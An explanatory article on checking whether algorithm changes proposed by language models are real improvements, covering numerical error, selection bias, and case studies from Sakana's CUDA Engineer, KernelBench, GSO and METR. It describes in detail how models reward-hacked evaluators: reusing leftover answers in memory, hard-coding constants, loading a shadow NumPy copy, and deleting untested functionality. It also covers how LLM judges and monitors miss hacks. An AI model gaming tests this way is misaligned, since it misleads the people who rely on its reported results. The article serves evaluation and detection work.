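# Checking whether algorithm changes proposed by language models are real improvements

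## What has to be shown before a change counts as an improvement

Researchers now use large language models to search for better algorithms automatically. The model proposes changed versions of a program, called candidates, and a second program, the evaluator, runs each one, tests its output and scores it. The model produces candidates faster than anyone can read them, so in practice the score determines which ones count as improvements. A high score may mean that the model has found a better algorithm, but it may also come from a gap in the tests, a lucky timing measurement, a loss of numerical accuracy, or a program that works well on the test problems and few others.

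### The search loop

*Automated near-term quantum algorithm discovery for molecular ground states* (Finger, Rapp and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that starts with a program and an evaluator supplied by the user. The system sends the program to a language model and asks for an improvement, and the model returns new code or a patch. The system runs the result in a sandbox, an environment sealed off from the rest of the computer. If the candidate passes the correctness checks, the system stores it in a database with its score. It then puts high-scoring programs from the database into the next prompt and repeats the process. At the end it outputs the program with the best score.

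The best-known example, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025), found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) ran it on 67 mathematical problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*. They note that AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of model samples, while its predecessor, FunSearch, used millions. *The Little Scientist* (2026) reports that FunSearch generated 2,000,000 programs for a single instance of one combinatorial problem, costing $800 to $1,400 in cloud computing. Its own search, which tests one hypothesis at a time, took 2,100 model calls. So even the smaller searches try far more candidates than a human programmer would.

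Companies already rely on algorithm changes proposed by language models. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), the company regularly uses the AlphaEvolve system to design its next generation of AI chips, and businesses in finance, logistics and drug discovery have used it on their own code.

### Four claims in one

The statement "this version is better" combines four claims, and any one of them can be false while the other three are true. The claims are that the candidate computes the right thing, that the evaluator measured the gain fairly, that the output stays accurate in floating-point arithmetic (the rounded arithmetic that computers use for real numbers), and that the gain holds on other inputs, problem sizes and machines.

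Proof is the strongest evidence that a candidate computes the right thing. Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to look for small Kakeya sets, sets of points that contain a line in every direction, in spaces built on a finite number system. For one construction, Google's reasoning system Deep Think derived a proof and a formula for the size of the set. AlphaProof, another Google system, then translated the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Such a proof covers infinitely many cases, which testing cannot do. But the method worked only where the proof was simple enough. In four dimensions, the argument involved elliptic curves and AlphaProof could not handle it, so the mathematicians checked it by hand. A proof of this kind also doesn't show that a candidate is fast, and unless it models rounding, it doesn't guarantee the digits that a computer will produce.

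Most candidates come without a proof, so the evaluator compares their output with that of a reference implementation, a trusted and usually slower program for the same task. Agreement shows only that the two match on the inputs tried. Occasionally the tests can cover every possible input. Nicholas Higham's *What is IEEE standard arithmetic* (2020) points out that one can easily check a square-root function on every 16-bit floating-point number, but not on every 64-bit one. A 16×16 matrix of 16-bit entries has 2^4096 possible bit patterns, so tests of a matrix routine cover only a small sample of its possible inputs.

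Tests also cover only the properties that their author thought to check. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark in which programs must schedule 300 database transactions, in three workloads of 100, to minimize total running time. The validity check confirmed that no transaction appeared twice in the returned list, but not that every transaction appeared. The best program from the search method AdaEvolve scheduled one transaction per workload, skipped the other 297 and passed. It scored 21,277, while the best program that scheduled every transaction scored 4,386. A missing check like this is an evaluator flaw, and raising the score through it is reward hacking, whether or not it was intended.

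Only two of AdaEvolve's forty independent runs found this trick. A study with three runs would have had about a 15% chance of including one of them, so the flaw could easily have gone unnoticed. Georgiev and colleagues saw a similar "cheating phenomenon" when their verifier checked a global condition, such as a function being positive everywhere, only at separate points. A function can pass such a check and still be negative between the points.

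A claimed speedup also needs evidence that it was measured fairly. A speedup is a ratio of two running times, and it is meaningful only if both programs did the same work under the same conditions and the timer covered all of that work. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a guide for users of AlphaEvolve, recommends running a candidate twice on the same input to confirm that the output is identical. It treats a run that finishes in microseconds as a likely sign of a hard-coded answer, and it advises keeping the scoring code in a file that the model cannot see. These checks catch known tricks, but a model searching for improvements may find others.

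In a reproduction, other people repeat the measurement with their own code or hardware. This can expose a faulty timer or a quirk of one machine, but its value depends on how much of the original setup the second team replaces. The scheduler that skipped 297 transactions, for example, would score just as well in any laboratory that reused the same validity check.

### Rounding and numerical accuracy

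A computer stores a real number with a fixed number of binary digits, 24 of them in the standard 32-bit format. The numbers it can represent are unevenly spaced, and the gap between neighbours doubles at each power of two. Just above 1 the gap is about 0.00000012, and near 300 million it is 32. *Floating Point Arithmetic* (2002), a chapter of Higham's textbook on numerical accuracy, defines the unit roundoff u as the bound on the relative error of rounding a number to the nearest one available. In 32-bit arithmetic u is 2^-24, or about 6 × 10^-8. In 64-bit arithmetic it is about 1.1 × 10^-16. The usual model of computer arithmetic applies the same bound to every single operation:

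computed result = exact result × (1 + δ), with |δ| ≤ u

A single floating-point operation is almost exact, but errors can become visible over a sequence of operations, and they depend on the order. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because neighbouring numbers at that size are 8 apart and the 1 is lost to rounding. Subtracting first gives the correct answer, 1.

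Fast programs often add numbers in a different order from the reference program. This is common in kernels, small programs that each run one operation, such as a matrix product, on a graphics processor (GPU). The reordering makes even a correct program's output differ slightly from the reference output, so an evaluator has to accept any result within a tolerance, the largest difference allowed. Under an absolute tolerance a, a computed value ŷ passes if |ŷ − y| ≤ a, where y is the reference value. Under a relative tolerance r, it passes if |ŷ − y| ≤ r|y|.

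With an absolute tolerance of 0.01, a program that always returns 0 passes wherever the true answers are smaller than 0.01, while a correctly rounded answer near 100 million can fail. A relative tolerance scales with the answer but becomes almost impossible to meet when the answer is close to zero. Many tests add the two and accept a difference of up to a + r|y|, where a is the absolute tolerance, r is the relative tolerance and y is the true answer.

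The forward error is the distance between the computed and the true answer. Numerical analysts also use the backward error, which Higham's *What Is Backward Error?* (2020) defines as the smallest change to the input that would make the computed answer exactly right. The lecture notes *Conditioning and FLOPS* give the example of approximating √2 by 1.4. The forward error is about 0.0142, or 1% in relative terms. Since 1.4 is the exact square root of 1.96, the backward error is 2 − 1.96 = 0.04, or 2%. A small backward error means that the program solved a nearby problem exactly. If the input data were already uncertain by that much, the answer is as accurate as the data justify.

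The condition number links the two errors. It measures how strongly a problem magnifies small relative changes in its input. For the square root it is 1/2, which is why a 2% change in the input corresponds to a 1% change in the output. The general rule is:

forward error ≲ condition number × backward error

The condition number is a property of the problem and its input, while the backward error is a property of the algorithm. Even a good algorithm loses digits on an ill-conditioned input, which is one with a large condition number. An algorithm is numerically stable if the rounding errors inside it stay about as small as the problem allows. Higham's *What is Numerical Stability?* (2020) distinguishes two main forms of stability. A backward stable algorithm always has a backward error of a modest multiple of u, and a forward stable one always has a forward error of about the condition number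 times u. Backward stability implies forward stability, but the converse is false. Some algorithms are stable only on some inputs, and a test set drawn from those inputs will not reveal the instability on the others.

Computing a variance shows how this can mislead an evaluator. Take the numbers 10,000, 10,001 and 10,002. Their mean is 10,001, the squared deviations from it are 1, 0 and 1, and the sample variance is 2/2 = 1. The direct method reads the data twice, once for the mean and once for the deviations. Statistics textbooks often give another formula for the sum of squared deviations, which needs only one reading:

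sum of the squares − (sum of the numbers)² / N

The two formulas are algebraically identical, and a model asked to speed up a variance routine could easily propose the change. Chan, Golub and Leveque (1983), in *Algorithms for Computing the Sample Variance*, warn that the one-pass formula "can be disastrous" numerically. Here the sum of the squares is 300,060,005 and the term to subtract is 300,060,003. In 32-bit arithmetic, where neighbouring numbers of that size are 32 apart, both round to 300,060,000, so the program returns a variance of 0.

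The problem itself explains only part of the error. Chan and colleagues show that the condition number of a variance is roughly the mean divided by the standard deviation, which is about 12,000 for these three numbers. Multiplying the condition number by u gives a relative error of about 0.07%, which a user should be prepared to accept from any algorithm. The one-pass program has an error of 100%. Its backward error is also large. The nearest data with zero variance are three copies of 10,001, a relative change of about 8 × 10^-5, which is more than a thousand times u. Multiplying this change by 12,000 gives about 1, or 100%, in line with the rule.

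For the numbers 1, 2 and 3, the one-pass formula correctly returns exactly 1. In tests on random inputs around zero, the new program would appear faster and just as accurate. The loss of accuracy shows up only on data with a large mean and a small spread. Matrix routines such as QR factorization can lose accuracy in a similar way.

Error analysis derives error bounds from the model of arithmetic above, so it does not depend on choosing test data that happen to expose a problem. Chan and colleagues give a bound for the one-pass formula that grows with the square of the condition number, while the bound for a one-pass method that updates a running mean grows only in proportion to it. The analysis also suggests a simple fix, which is to subtract one of the data points from all of them. This turns the example into 0, 1 and 2, for which the textbook formula gives the right answer, still in one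 pass. Error bounds describe the worst case, and typical errors may be far smaller. They also apply to the algorithm as written down, so a program with a mistake in it can exceed them.

A tester therefore cannot use one fixed tolerance for all inputs. Chan and colleagues judge variance algorithms against the condition number times u. A tolerance well below that value rejects sound programs on ill-conditioned inputs, while one loose enough for the worst inputs accepts poor programs on well-conditioned ones.

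### Why the winner of a search looks better than it is

Running times vary from one run to the next, because of other processes, temperature and the placement of data in memory. Suppose a search produces 1,000 candidates, none of them truly faster or slower than the original, and the noise in each timing has a standard deviation of 1%. About two thirds of the candidates will appear to be within 1% of the original. The search keeps only the best one, though. For independent readings from a normal distribution, Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, approximate the expected largest of n readings, in standard deviations, as:

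(0.2069 × ln(ln n) + 0.942)^4

For n = 1,000 this is 3.24, so the winner will look about 3.2% faster than the original. A fresh measurement of the same candidate will on average show no gain, because the apparent gain was entirely noise. This upward bias in the score of a winner chosen from many noisy measurements is the selection effect. Noise alone would produce a reading that high roughly once in 1,500 tries, so it would be strong evidence for a single candidate picked in advance, but it is the expected result for the best of 1,000 candidates.

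The bias grows slowly with the number of candidates, from 1.5 standard deviations for 10 to 2.5 for 100 and 4.9 for a million. Averaging 100 independent timings of every candidate would reduce the noise to 0.1% and the false gain to about 0.3%, but it would take a hundred times as long. Timing only the winner again is much faster.

Real searches usually contain some candidates that do help, so part of the winner's measured gain is real, but the score still exaggerates it. Suppose the true effects also follow a normal distribution around zero, with a standard deviation of 0.5%. The readings then have a standard deviation of about 1.1%, and the best of 1,000 will show a gain of about 3.6%. On average, only a fifth of that, about 0.7%, is real.

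The same reasoning applies when people compare search methods by their best result. Oved and colleagues ran three methods on five tasks, with forty independent runs of 200 iterations for each method. On a task about planning data transfers between cloud regions, EvoX had the lowest expected score of the three methods with one run and the highest with forty. A best score is therefore hard to interpret without the number of attempts.

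Repeated timing removes noise that changes from run to run, but not the bias that comes from using a fixed set of test problems. Suppose that a candidate's advantage varies from problem to problem with a standard deviation of 10% and averages zero over all the problems a user might have. Its average over a test set of 50 problems will typically differ from zero by about 1.4% because of which problems are in the set. The best of 1,000 such candidates will show a gain of about 4.6%. Timing it again on those 50 problems will give the same 4.6%, even though its expected gain on 50 new problems is zero.

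The loop makes this worse because it builds each round on the winners of the last. Code that happens to suit the 50 problems goes into the next prompt, and the next round selects the versions that suit them even better. This can happen even if the model never sees the test data, because every score carries a little information about the data. *Autonomous Discovery of Wireless Communications Algorithms* (2026) compares the risk to overfitting in machine learning, where a system learns the peculiarities of its training examples. The paper includes overfitting to the simulated radio channels and to the hardware on which the evaluator runs.

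The standard remedy is to keep a held-out set of inputs or problems that the search never uses, and to use it only to judge the search's result. Google Cloud advises users to validate winners on such data after the experiment. If developers restart the search when the held-out score is disappointing and then check the score again, they are using it to choose between candidates, and after enough rounds it becomes biased in the same way as the score on the original test set.

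A held-out set also supports conclusions only about inputs like those it contains. Finger and colleagues searched for quantum algorithms that compute the lowest energy of three small molecules. The search used a few distances between the atoms, and the winning algorithms kept the required precision when tested at other distances. This is good evidence that they work for other geometries of the same molecules, but very little evidence that they work for a fourth molecule. *SeaEvo* (2026), which presents another search system, similarly cautions that programs may be incorrect, inefficient or brittle outside their benchmark environment, and recommends robustness tests and human review before deployment. Testing new inputs on the original machine also can't show whether a speedup depends on that machine, which can only be checked by running the candidate on different hardware.

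## Sakana AI's CUDA Engineer and the speedups that vanished

In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system in which language models write kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its graphics processors. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (Halfacree, 2025) reported the company's claim that its kernels ran common operations 10 to 100 times faster than PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks. Within a day, outside users reran some of the kernels and found that the largest gains did not exist.

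In the system described in *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025), language models first rewrite PyTorch code as a plain function and then translate the function into a CUDA kernel. If the kernel fails to compile or returns wrong numbers, the error goes back to the model for another attempt. A search like the one described above then tries to make the working kernel faster. It shows the models up to five correct kernels, sorted from slowest to fastest, and samples 40 new ones per operation. The system also keeps an archive of its kernels and uses them as examples for new tasks. The model calls cost about $15 per operation.

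The tasks came from KernelBench, a set of 250 PyTorch programs. One hundred are single operations such as a matrix product, another hundred are short sequences of operations, and fifty are whole neural networks. Each PyTorch program is the reference for both correctness and speed, and the test inputs are random.

On the project's web page, Lange and colleagues reported a speedup of 381 times for instance normalization, which rescales each channel of each image to a standard mean and spread. They reported a speedup of 147 times for multiplying two lower triangular matrices, which have only zeros above the diagonal. The median speedup over all 250 tasks was 1.34 times, so speedups this large were rare.

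### An answer left in memory

One kernel that Sakana had listed as about 150 times faster than PyTorch ran about three times slower when outside users timed it. An X user called main_horse helped find out why the evaluator had accepted such kernels. According to an early account in the newsletter *Import AI 401* (Clark, 2025), the system had exploited the way the evaluation code handled memory to avoid the correctness check.

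A commenter called porridgeraisin explained the exploit using the triangular matrix product. The evaluator ran the reference first. PyTorch multiplied the two matrices and stored the product in a temporary block of memory. It set everything above the diagonal to zero in a separate copy, then released the temporary block. The product of two lower triangular matrices is already lower triangular, so the released block held the correct answer.

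The evaluator then ran the candidate, which allocated an output block of the same size. PyTorch reuses released memory without clearing it, because clearing takes time, so the candidate received the block that still contained the answer. A kernel that wrote nothing to the block would return a correct result in almost no time.

Running the candidate kernel before the reference exposed the flaw. With no answer in memory to reuse, the kernel failed the comparison. Rerunning the unchanged script on another machine would not have revealed the problem. An evaluator can also fill the output block with an impossible value before calling the kernel, so that any entry the kernel fails to write shows up as an error.

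The problem was already known six days before Sakana's announcement, when *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) described tests on KernelBench by METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do. METR had removed one result that was "way too fast". It believed the kernel had received the memory block used by the correct reference solution. METR found this by inspecting solutions by hand, which is feasible for a few suspicious results but not for the roughly 30,000 kernels in Sakana's archive.

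Sakana admitted the error within days. In a statement quoted by Halfacree, the company wrote that the system had avoided the correctness check "in a number of cases" and had found other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. It also apologized to its readers for the oversight. Sakana's chief executive, David Ha, told Nikkei Asia that preliminary corrected gains would be "closer to the 10% to 100% level", or a speedup of 1.1 to 2 times, according to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*.

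### Correct output and still no improvement

Sakana first closed the memory loophole and corrected its paper. In the corrected version, Lange and colleagues report a speedup of about 4 times for instance normalization instead of 381. For the triangular product, the final kernel ran at 0.44 to 4.41 times PyTorch's speed, depending on the search settings. The median speedup stayed at 1.34 times, but a few wrong extreme values barely change a median. Lange and colleagues still claimed gains of 50 times or more for multiplying by a diagonal matrix and for some sequences built around a 3D convolution, a standard image-processing step.

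In September 2025, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun et al., 2025) overturned those claims with a revised system and a much more critical analysis. It reproduces two kernels as examples of "cheating", one 51 times and the other 124 times faster than PyTorch. Both return the right numbers on the benchmark, so neither a stricter comparison nor a change in execution order would reject them.

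The 51-fold gain came from the diagonal matrix task. A diagonal matrix has zeros everywhere except on its diagonal, so multiplying by it only scales each row of the other matrix by one number. The PyTorch reference built the full matrix, zeros included, and ran a general matrix multiplication. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, that means about 69 billion multiplications where 17 million are enough. The kernel just scales the rows, which one line of ordinary PyTorch could also do. The speedup over the reference is real, but it is almost no evidence of the kernel's quality.

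In the 124-fold case, the task has the same correct output for every input. It applies a convolution, averages the result down to a single value at each position, and then applies softmax, a function that turns a list of values into positive shares that add up to 1. The softmax of a single value is always 1, and the remaining steps turn this 1 into another constant. The model wrote that constant into the kernel, with a comment explaining why. The code still contains the convolution loops but never uses their result, so the compiler can delete them.

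To measure how much such tasks affected the results, Lange and colleagues filtered the 200 tasks in KernelBench's first two levels. They removed tasks whose outputs all lay between −0.01 and 0.01, barely varied between random inputs, or were nearly uniform along one dimension. They also asked a language model to identify reference implementations that did redundant work. Their revised system's average speedup was 3.13 times on all 200 tasks, but 1.49 times without the nearly 90 tasks that failed the filter.

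A score on an excluded task is poor evidence, but the kernel that earned it may still be sound. The filter removed an ordinary softmax task, for example, because its outputs are tiny. Softmax outputs add up to 1, so when there are many of them, each is small enough for a kernel that returns zeros to pass.

### What was left

The same paper introduces robust-kbench, a smaller benchmark with stricter tests. A kernel must give correct results across several input sizes, weight initialization methods and random seeds, with absolute and relative tolerances of 0.00001. The benchmark also includes backward passes, which compute gradients during training, and offers more than one timing method. Before a kernel runs on the GPU, language models predict whether it will compile, access memory properly and return the right numbers. Their predictions were only 73% to 82% accurate on sets of 30 kernels,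 so they serve as a filter to save GPU time, and kernels that pass it must still be tested on the GPU.

Lange and colleagues compared the resulting kernels with ordinary PyTorch and with torch.compile, PyTorch's own automatic optimizer. The speedups for the eight forward kernels on an H100, an Nvidia data-centre GPU, were:

| Operation | Against PyTorch | Against torch.compile |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 12.52 | 0.18 |
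| RMS normalization (Llama) | 3.93 | 2.39 |
| Convolution, ReLU and pooling | 3.40 | 5.49 |
| Linear layer with ReLU | 2.65 | 5.58 |
| ResNet block | 2.49 | 2.59 |
| Linear layer | 2.21 | 6.16 |
| Llama feed-forward block | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Cross-entropy loss | 0.91 | 24.87 |

Whether a kernel counts as an improvement can depend on the baseline. The layer normalization kernel has the largest speedup of the eight over ordinary PyTorch, but torch.compile produces code more than five times as fast as the kernel. The cross-entropy kernel is slower than ordinary PyTorch, but a paper that compared it only with torch.compile could claim a 25-fold speedup. A user would pick whichever existing version is faster, and five of the eight kernels are faster than that version, by factors of 2.2 to 3.4. None of the four backward kernels gains more than 20%.

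These gains are respectable but far below 381 times. They also depend on the machine. The ResNet kernel's speedup over PyTorch falls from 2.49 times on the H100 to 1.34 times on an RTX 4090, a consumer card. Some kernels also lost speed on input sizes that the search had not used.

Researchers still use the original archive, with precautions. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compares its own kernels with Sakana's on 59 KernelBench problems. For each problem, the researchers reviewed the code of Sakana's fastest supposedly correct kernel and moved on to the next fastest if it gamed the benchmark or merely called PyTorch. They used Sakana's published speedups without rerunning the kernels, so they did not check the timings.

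### How the benchmark changed

KernelBench's developers also revised the benchmark. *KernelBench v0.1*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, lists four common forms of reward hacking, each of which requires a different check.

Some candidates only call PyTorch or one of Nvidia's libraries, so their output is correct but the model has not written a kernel. *Static Kernel Code Checker*, a proposed addition to KernelBench from January 2026, searches the source text for forbidden library calls and for code that falls back on PyTorch when the kernel fails. The checker matches text patterns, so a model could evade it by writing the same call in an unfamiliar way.

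Other candidates do contain a CUDA kernel but never call it, and use a simpler or existing implementation instead. A text search can find the kernel without showing that it is never used. A profiler records what runs on the GPU, so it can show whether the kernel ran.

The lab's list also includes the kernel that does nothing and returns the answer the reference left in memory. Reversing the order of execution or overwriting that memory prevents this, but a candidate may be able to find the answer elsewhere. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a "kernel" by OpenAI's model o3 that located the correct answer inside the running scoring program and returned it. A safer evaluator keeps the reference answer in a separate process that the candidate cannot access. Returning answers cached from earlier calls is a related problem that also arose in a contest to speed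 up matrix routines.

The fourth form is faulty timing. A GPU takes its work from queues called streams. The main processor puts a kernel into a stream and carries on without waiting for it to finish, so a clock stopped at that point measures only how long it took to submit the work. Evaluators can instead place timing markers in the stream, but these can miss work that a candidate moves to another stream, because the GPU can reach the end marker while that work is still running. The evaluator therefore has to wait for all streams to finish before stopping the clock. METR could not time such solutions reliably and left out 17 that used streams.

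Timing can also mislead when no candidate is exploiting a flaw in the benchmark. Starting a kernel takes a few microseconds, and dozens of the original KernelBench tasks ran for little longer than that. If a task takes 13 microseconds, 10 of them for starting the kernel, making the calculation twice as fast would reduce the total only to 11.5 microseconds, while a trivial change in how the program starts the kernel could look like a large gain. The Stanford lab therefore resized the tasks in the first two levels to run for 1 to 15 milliseconds. The task for ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, went from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds.

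Some of Sakana's remaining speedups may have the same problem. In robust-kbench, the speed test for the backward pass of a linear layer uses a batch of 64 inputs and a layer with 128 input features and 10 outputs. Each matrix product needs about 82,000 multiplications, which is very little work for an H100, so launching the kernels probably accounts for much of the measured time.

The lab also repaired tasks whose outputs were constant or close to zero, including the softmax of a single value. It added an option to draw test inputs from several distributions, some strictly positive, because numbers scattered around zero can hide numerical errors. But the default is still the standard normal distribution, and auditors have since found errors in kernels that had passed as correct.

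### Comparing a claimed time with the hardware limit

One check needs neither the candidate's code nor a second measurement. A GPU can move only so many bytes and perform only so many operations per second, so every task has a shortest possible runtime:

shortest time = max(bytes moved / memory bandwidth, operations / peak operations per second)

The Stanford lab calculates the minimum time needed to multiply two 4096×4096 matrices of 16-bit numbers on an H100. The usual method requires 2 × 4096³, or about 137 billion, additions and multiplications, which take at least 0.138 milliseconds at a peak rate of 990 trillion per second. Reading both matrices and writing the result moves about 100 million bytes, which takes 0.03 milliseconds at 3.35 trillion bytes per second. The larger of these times is the limit, so a claimed time of 0.05 milliseconds would point to an error in the test or the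 timer.

The same arithmetic would have cast doubt on the 381-fold claim. Suppose instance normalization runs on 67 million 32-bit numbers. The kernel must read 268 million bytes and write as many, which takes at least 0.16 milliseconds on an H100. If the kernel were 381 times faster than PyTorch, PyTorch would need at least 61 milliseconds and would be using less than 0.3% of the available bandwidth, which is hard to believe of a mature library. A simple program that reads the data three times, for the mean, the spread and the rescaling, and then writes the result would need only about 0.32 milliseconds at full bandwidth. The corrected speedup of about 4 implies a PyTorch time of at least 0.64 milliseconds, which is plausible.

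Counting operations is more useful for the triangular product. Skipping every multiplication by zero leaves about a sixth of the work of a full matrix product. A kernel that does arithmetic at the same rate and precision as PyTorch can therefore run at most about 6 times as fast, far short of 147 times.

The limit has to reflect the least work that the task requires, which may be less than the reference does. For the diagonal matrix task, a limit calculated from the operations of a full matrix product would wrongly flag the 51-fold kernel as impossibly fast. The memory limit is safer because any method must read the inputs it depends on and write the output, but it holds only for data too large to stay in the GPU's fast on-chip cache between runs.

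A time above the limit proves little, since a kernel can cheat and still be slow enough to look plausible. But the check is quick enough to run on every candidate. *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard* describes a system that runs it automatically in live kernel competitions, alongside fixed rules and a language model that reviews the code.

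## Performance patches to real software that pass every test without a real speedup

A patch to a large software library is harder to judge than a single kernel because there is usually no simple formula for the shortest possible runtime, and the library's tests cover only part of what it does. GSO (Global Software Optimization) is a benchmark in which language models try to speed up such libraries. Many of the models' patches passed every correctness test without being real improvements.

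Shetty, Jain and colleagues (2025) built the 102 tasks in *GSO* from the histories of 10 open-source projects, including the data-analysis library pandas and the image library Pillow. They used a language model to find past changes in which an expert had made the code faster and to write tests that measure its speed. They ran these tests on the code before and after each change, kept the changes with a large speedup and reviewed them by hand.

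For each task, a model that can run commands and edit files receives the old code and one of the speed tests, and returns a patch. Further tests, which the model never sees, then compare the patched code with the expert's version. For each test i, let sᵢ be the expert's running time divided by the model's. The overall result is the harmonic mean of these ratios:

S = n / (1/s₁ + 1/s₂ + … + 1/sₙ)

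The patch succeeds if its output is correct and S, the harmonic mean of its speed relative to the expert's patch across the tests, is at least 0.95, meaning it achieves at least 95% of the expert's speedup. The harmonic mean keeps one very high result from hiding a poor one. A patch that runs 1,000 times as fast as the expert's on one test and a tenth as fast on another has a geometric mean of 10, but a harmonic mean of only 0.2.

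In May 2025, the best model succeeded on fewer than 5% of GSO's tasks with a single attempt. By the following winter, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 25%, according to GSO's developers.

### What the tests missed

Shetty and Jain (November 2025) reported that on average 30% of a model's attempts were reward hacks. The correctness tests caught some of them, but 18% of all attempts were hacks that passed. For OpenAI's o3, that figure was as high as 30%.

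Most of these hacks were not fast enough to match the expert. Hacks that met the 95% requirement made up 1% to 5% of attempts, which is still a large share on a benchmark where the best model had recently succeeded less than 5% of the time. When the developers stopped counting hacks as successes, o3 fell from second place to sixth.

In one case, o3 added a file that Python runs automatically at startup. The file hid the copy of the numerical library NumPy that o3 was supposed to improve. It then loaded another copy already installed on the machine, with one function replaced, so the evaluator timed the wrong copy.

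A Claude model had to speed up a function that selects rows from a data set. If the row numbers are consecutive, the program can take a single slice, which is about 100 times faster than collecting the rows one by one. The expert's patch checks whether the row numbers are consecutive by comparing each one with a counter. The model's patch checks only the first, middle and last numbers, so it treats 0, 1, 2, 7, 4 as consecutive and returns row 3 where the user asked for row 7. The tests used consecutive, reversed and random row numbers, and random numbers almost never match a consecutive sequence in those three positions.

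A Gemini model sped up Pydantic, a library for checking data, by deleting the code that registers newly created classes. Creating a class became almost instant, but users could no longer save some of the resulting objects, which none of the tests checked.

These last two patches do run faster, but they break the software. One extra test for each would have revealed the breakage, but it is hard to know which test to write before seeing the patch.

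### Using a model to read the patch

GSO's developers responded with HackDetector, which uses a language model as a judge. For each patch, it assembles the relevant tests, the expert's patch, the model's patch and a short rubric that defines what counts as an improvement and what as gaming the benchmark. GPT-5 evaluates this material several times independently and returns a verdict with reasons each time. The majority verdict becomes the label, and its share of the votes becomes the confidence, so four votes out of five give 80%.

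Voting reduces only the errors that vary between readings. If each verdict were right 80% of the time and the errors were independent, a majority of five would be right 94% of the time. But a model may make the same mistake about a patch in all five readings, and the detector would then report a wrong verdict with 100% confidence.

Shetty and Jain tuned the detector and its rubric by checking hundreds of detected hacks by hand. They do not report how often the detector and the human reviewers agreed. Checking detected hacks can reveal false positives, but not hacks that the detector missed.

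Similar judges agree with human reviewers fairly often. In *Shortcutting the Fix* (2026), two researchers reviewed 400 runs in which a model tried to fix software bugs. They agreed with the judge 87.8% of the time on whether the model had attempted an exploit, and 82.3% on whether the exploit had succeeded. In one of the four test settings, agreement on success fell to 70%, mainly because the judge reported successes that the researchers did not see.

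Asking a second model to judge may add less than it appears to. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts, judges from Anthropic and OpenAI agreed on 93.6% of runs. In a human audit, each matched the human label in only 19 of 25 cases. The audit concentrated on disagreements, so it probably understates the judges' accuracy. But even where the two judges agreed, the human reviewer disagreed in 5 of 23 cases.

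### METR's finding and a small reproduction

In June 2025, METR found frequent reward hacking by o3. On one of its research-engineering tasks, o3 eventually hacked in every run, but across a broader set of software tasks the rate was only 0.7%. METR suggests the rates differ partly because the research tasks showed the model the entire scoring function. That explanation supports Google Cloud's advice to keep the scoring code hidden from the model.

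METR also tested whether different instructions would reduce reward hacking on a task about speeding up a training script, running each version 20 times. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces the rates. With the original instructions, o3 planned a hack in 80% of runs. The rate stayed at 80% when "Please do not cheat" was added, rose to 95% when the instructions asked for methods that the task's designer intended, and fell to 70% with "Please do not reward hack". The difference between 70% and 80% is two runs, which could easily be chance.

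Misunderstanding the task does not seem to explain this behaviour. After o3 produced a plan to hack a kernel task, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

A software engineer later repeated the training-script task, in which the goal is to make the script run faster while producing nearly the same trained model. The obvious hack is to copy the reference model's weights and skip the training. A language model judge found hacks in 10 of 10 runs by o3. Telling o3 not to copy the reference model made no difference, but warning it that any attempt at cheating would lead to disqualification reduced the count to 3 of 10. When the engineer rewrote the task as an informal request from a colleague, the hacking returned.

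Chance alone would rarely produce a drop from 10 hacks to 3, but three hacks in ten runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The engineer also tried several wordings, so the best result may partly be luck. The judge had passed only a brief check on a few examples, so it may have missed hacks among the seven runs it accepted.

All of this evidence concerns a model from early 2025, but the problem persists in newer models. METR (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had evaluated with its standard agent software. METR was estimating the length of the tasks that the model can complete half the time, measured by how long they would take a human. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, the estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as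 failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

### Missed hacks and false accusations

In *EVILGENIE*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) measured both missed hacks and false alarms on programming-contest problems. They let models read and edit the test files, then compared several judges with human review. The human reviewers identified 12 hacks among 308 submissions from two coding agents. As a judge, GPT-5 missed 2 of the 12 (17%) and wrongly flagged 3 of the other 296 (1%). Most of these errors involved problems whose own tests were faulty, where it is debatable what counts as a hack. The humans reviewed only submissions flagged by at least one automatic method, so these figures exclude any hack that all the methods missed.

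Even a low rate of false alarms can produce mostly false accusations if hacks are rare. Let h be the share of runs that are hacks, m the share of hacks that the judge misses, and f the share of honest runs that it flags. The share of accusations that are correct is:

h(1 − m) / (h(1 − m) + (1 − h)f)

Gabor and colleagues compare their results with METR's evaluation of GPT-5, which found 18 hacks in 789 runs. METR's monitor had the same 17% miss rate but a 4.6% false-alarm rate. At those rates, it would catch 15 of the 18 hacks and also flag about 35 legitimate runs, so roughly 70% of its flags would be false. If 30% of runs were hacks, the average on GSO, only about 11% of the monitor's flags would be false.

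METR therefore uses its monitor only to choose runs for people to review. It also searches for suspiciously high scores. In one comparison, both methods found the same two hacks, the monitor alone found two more, and the score search alone found one more. METR notes that even human reviewers may need to read carefully and know the task to recognise a hack when the model does not describe its strategy.

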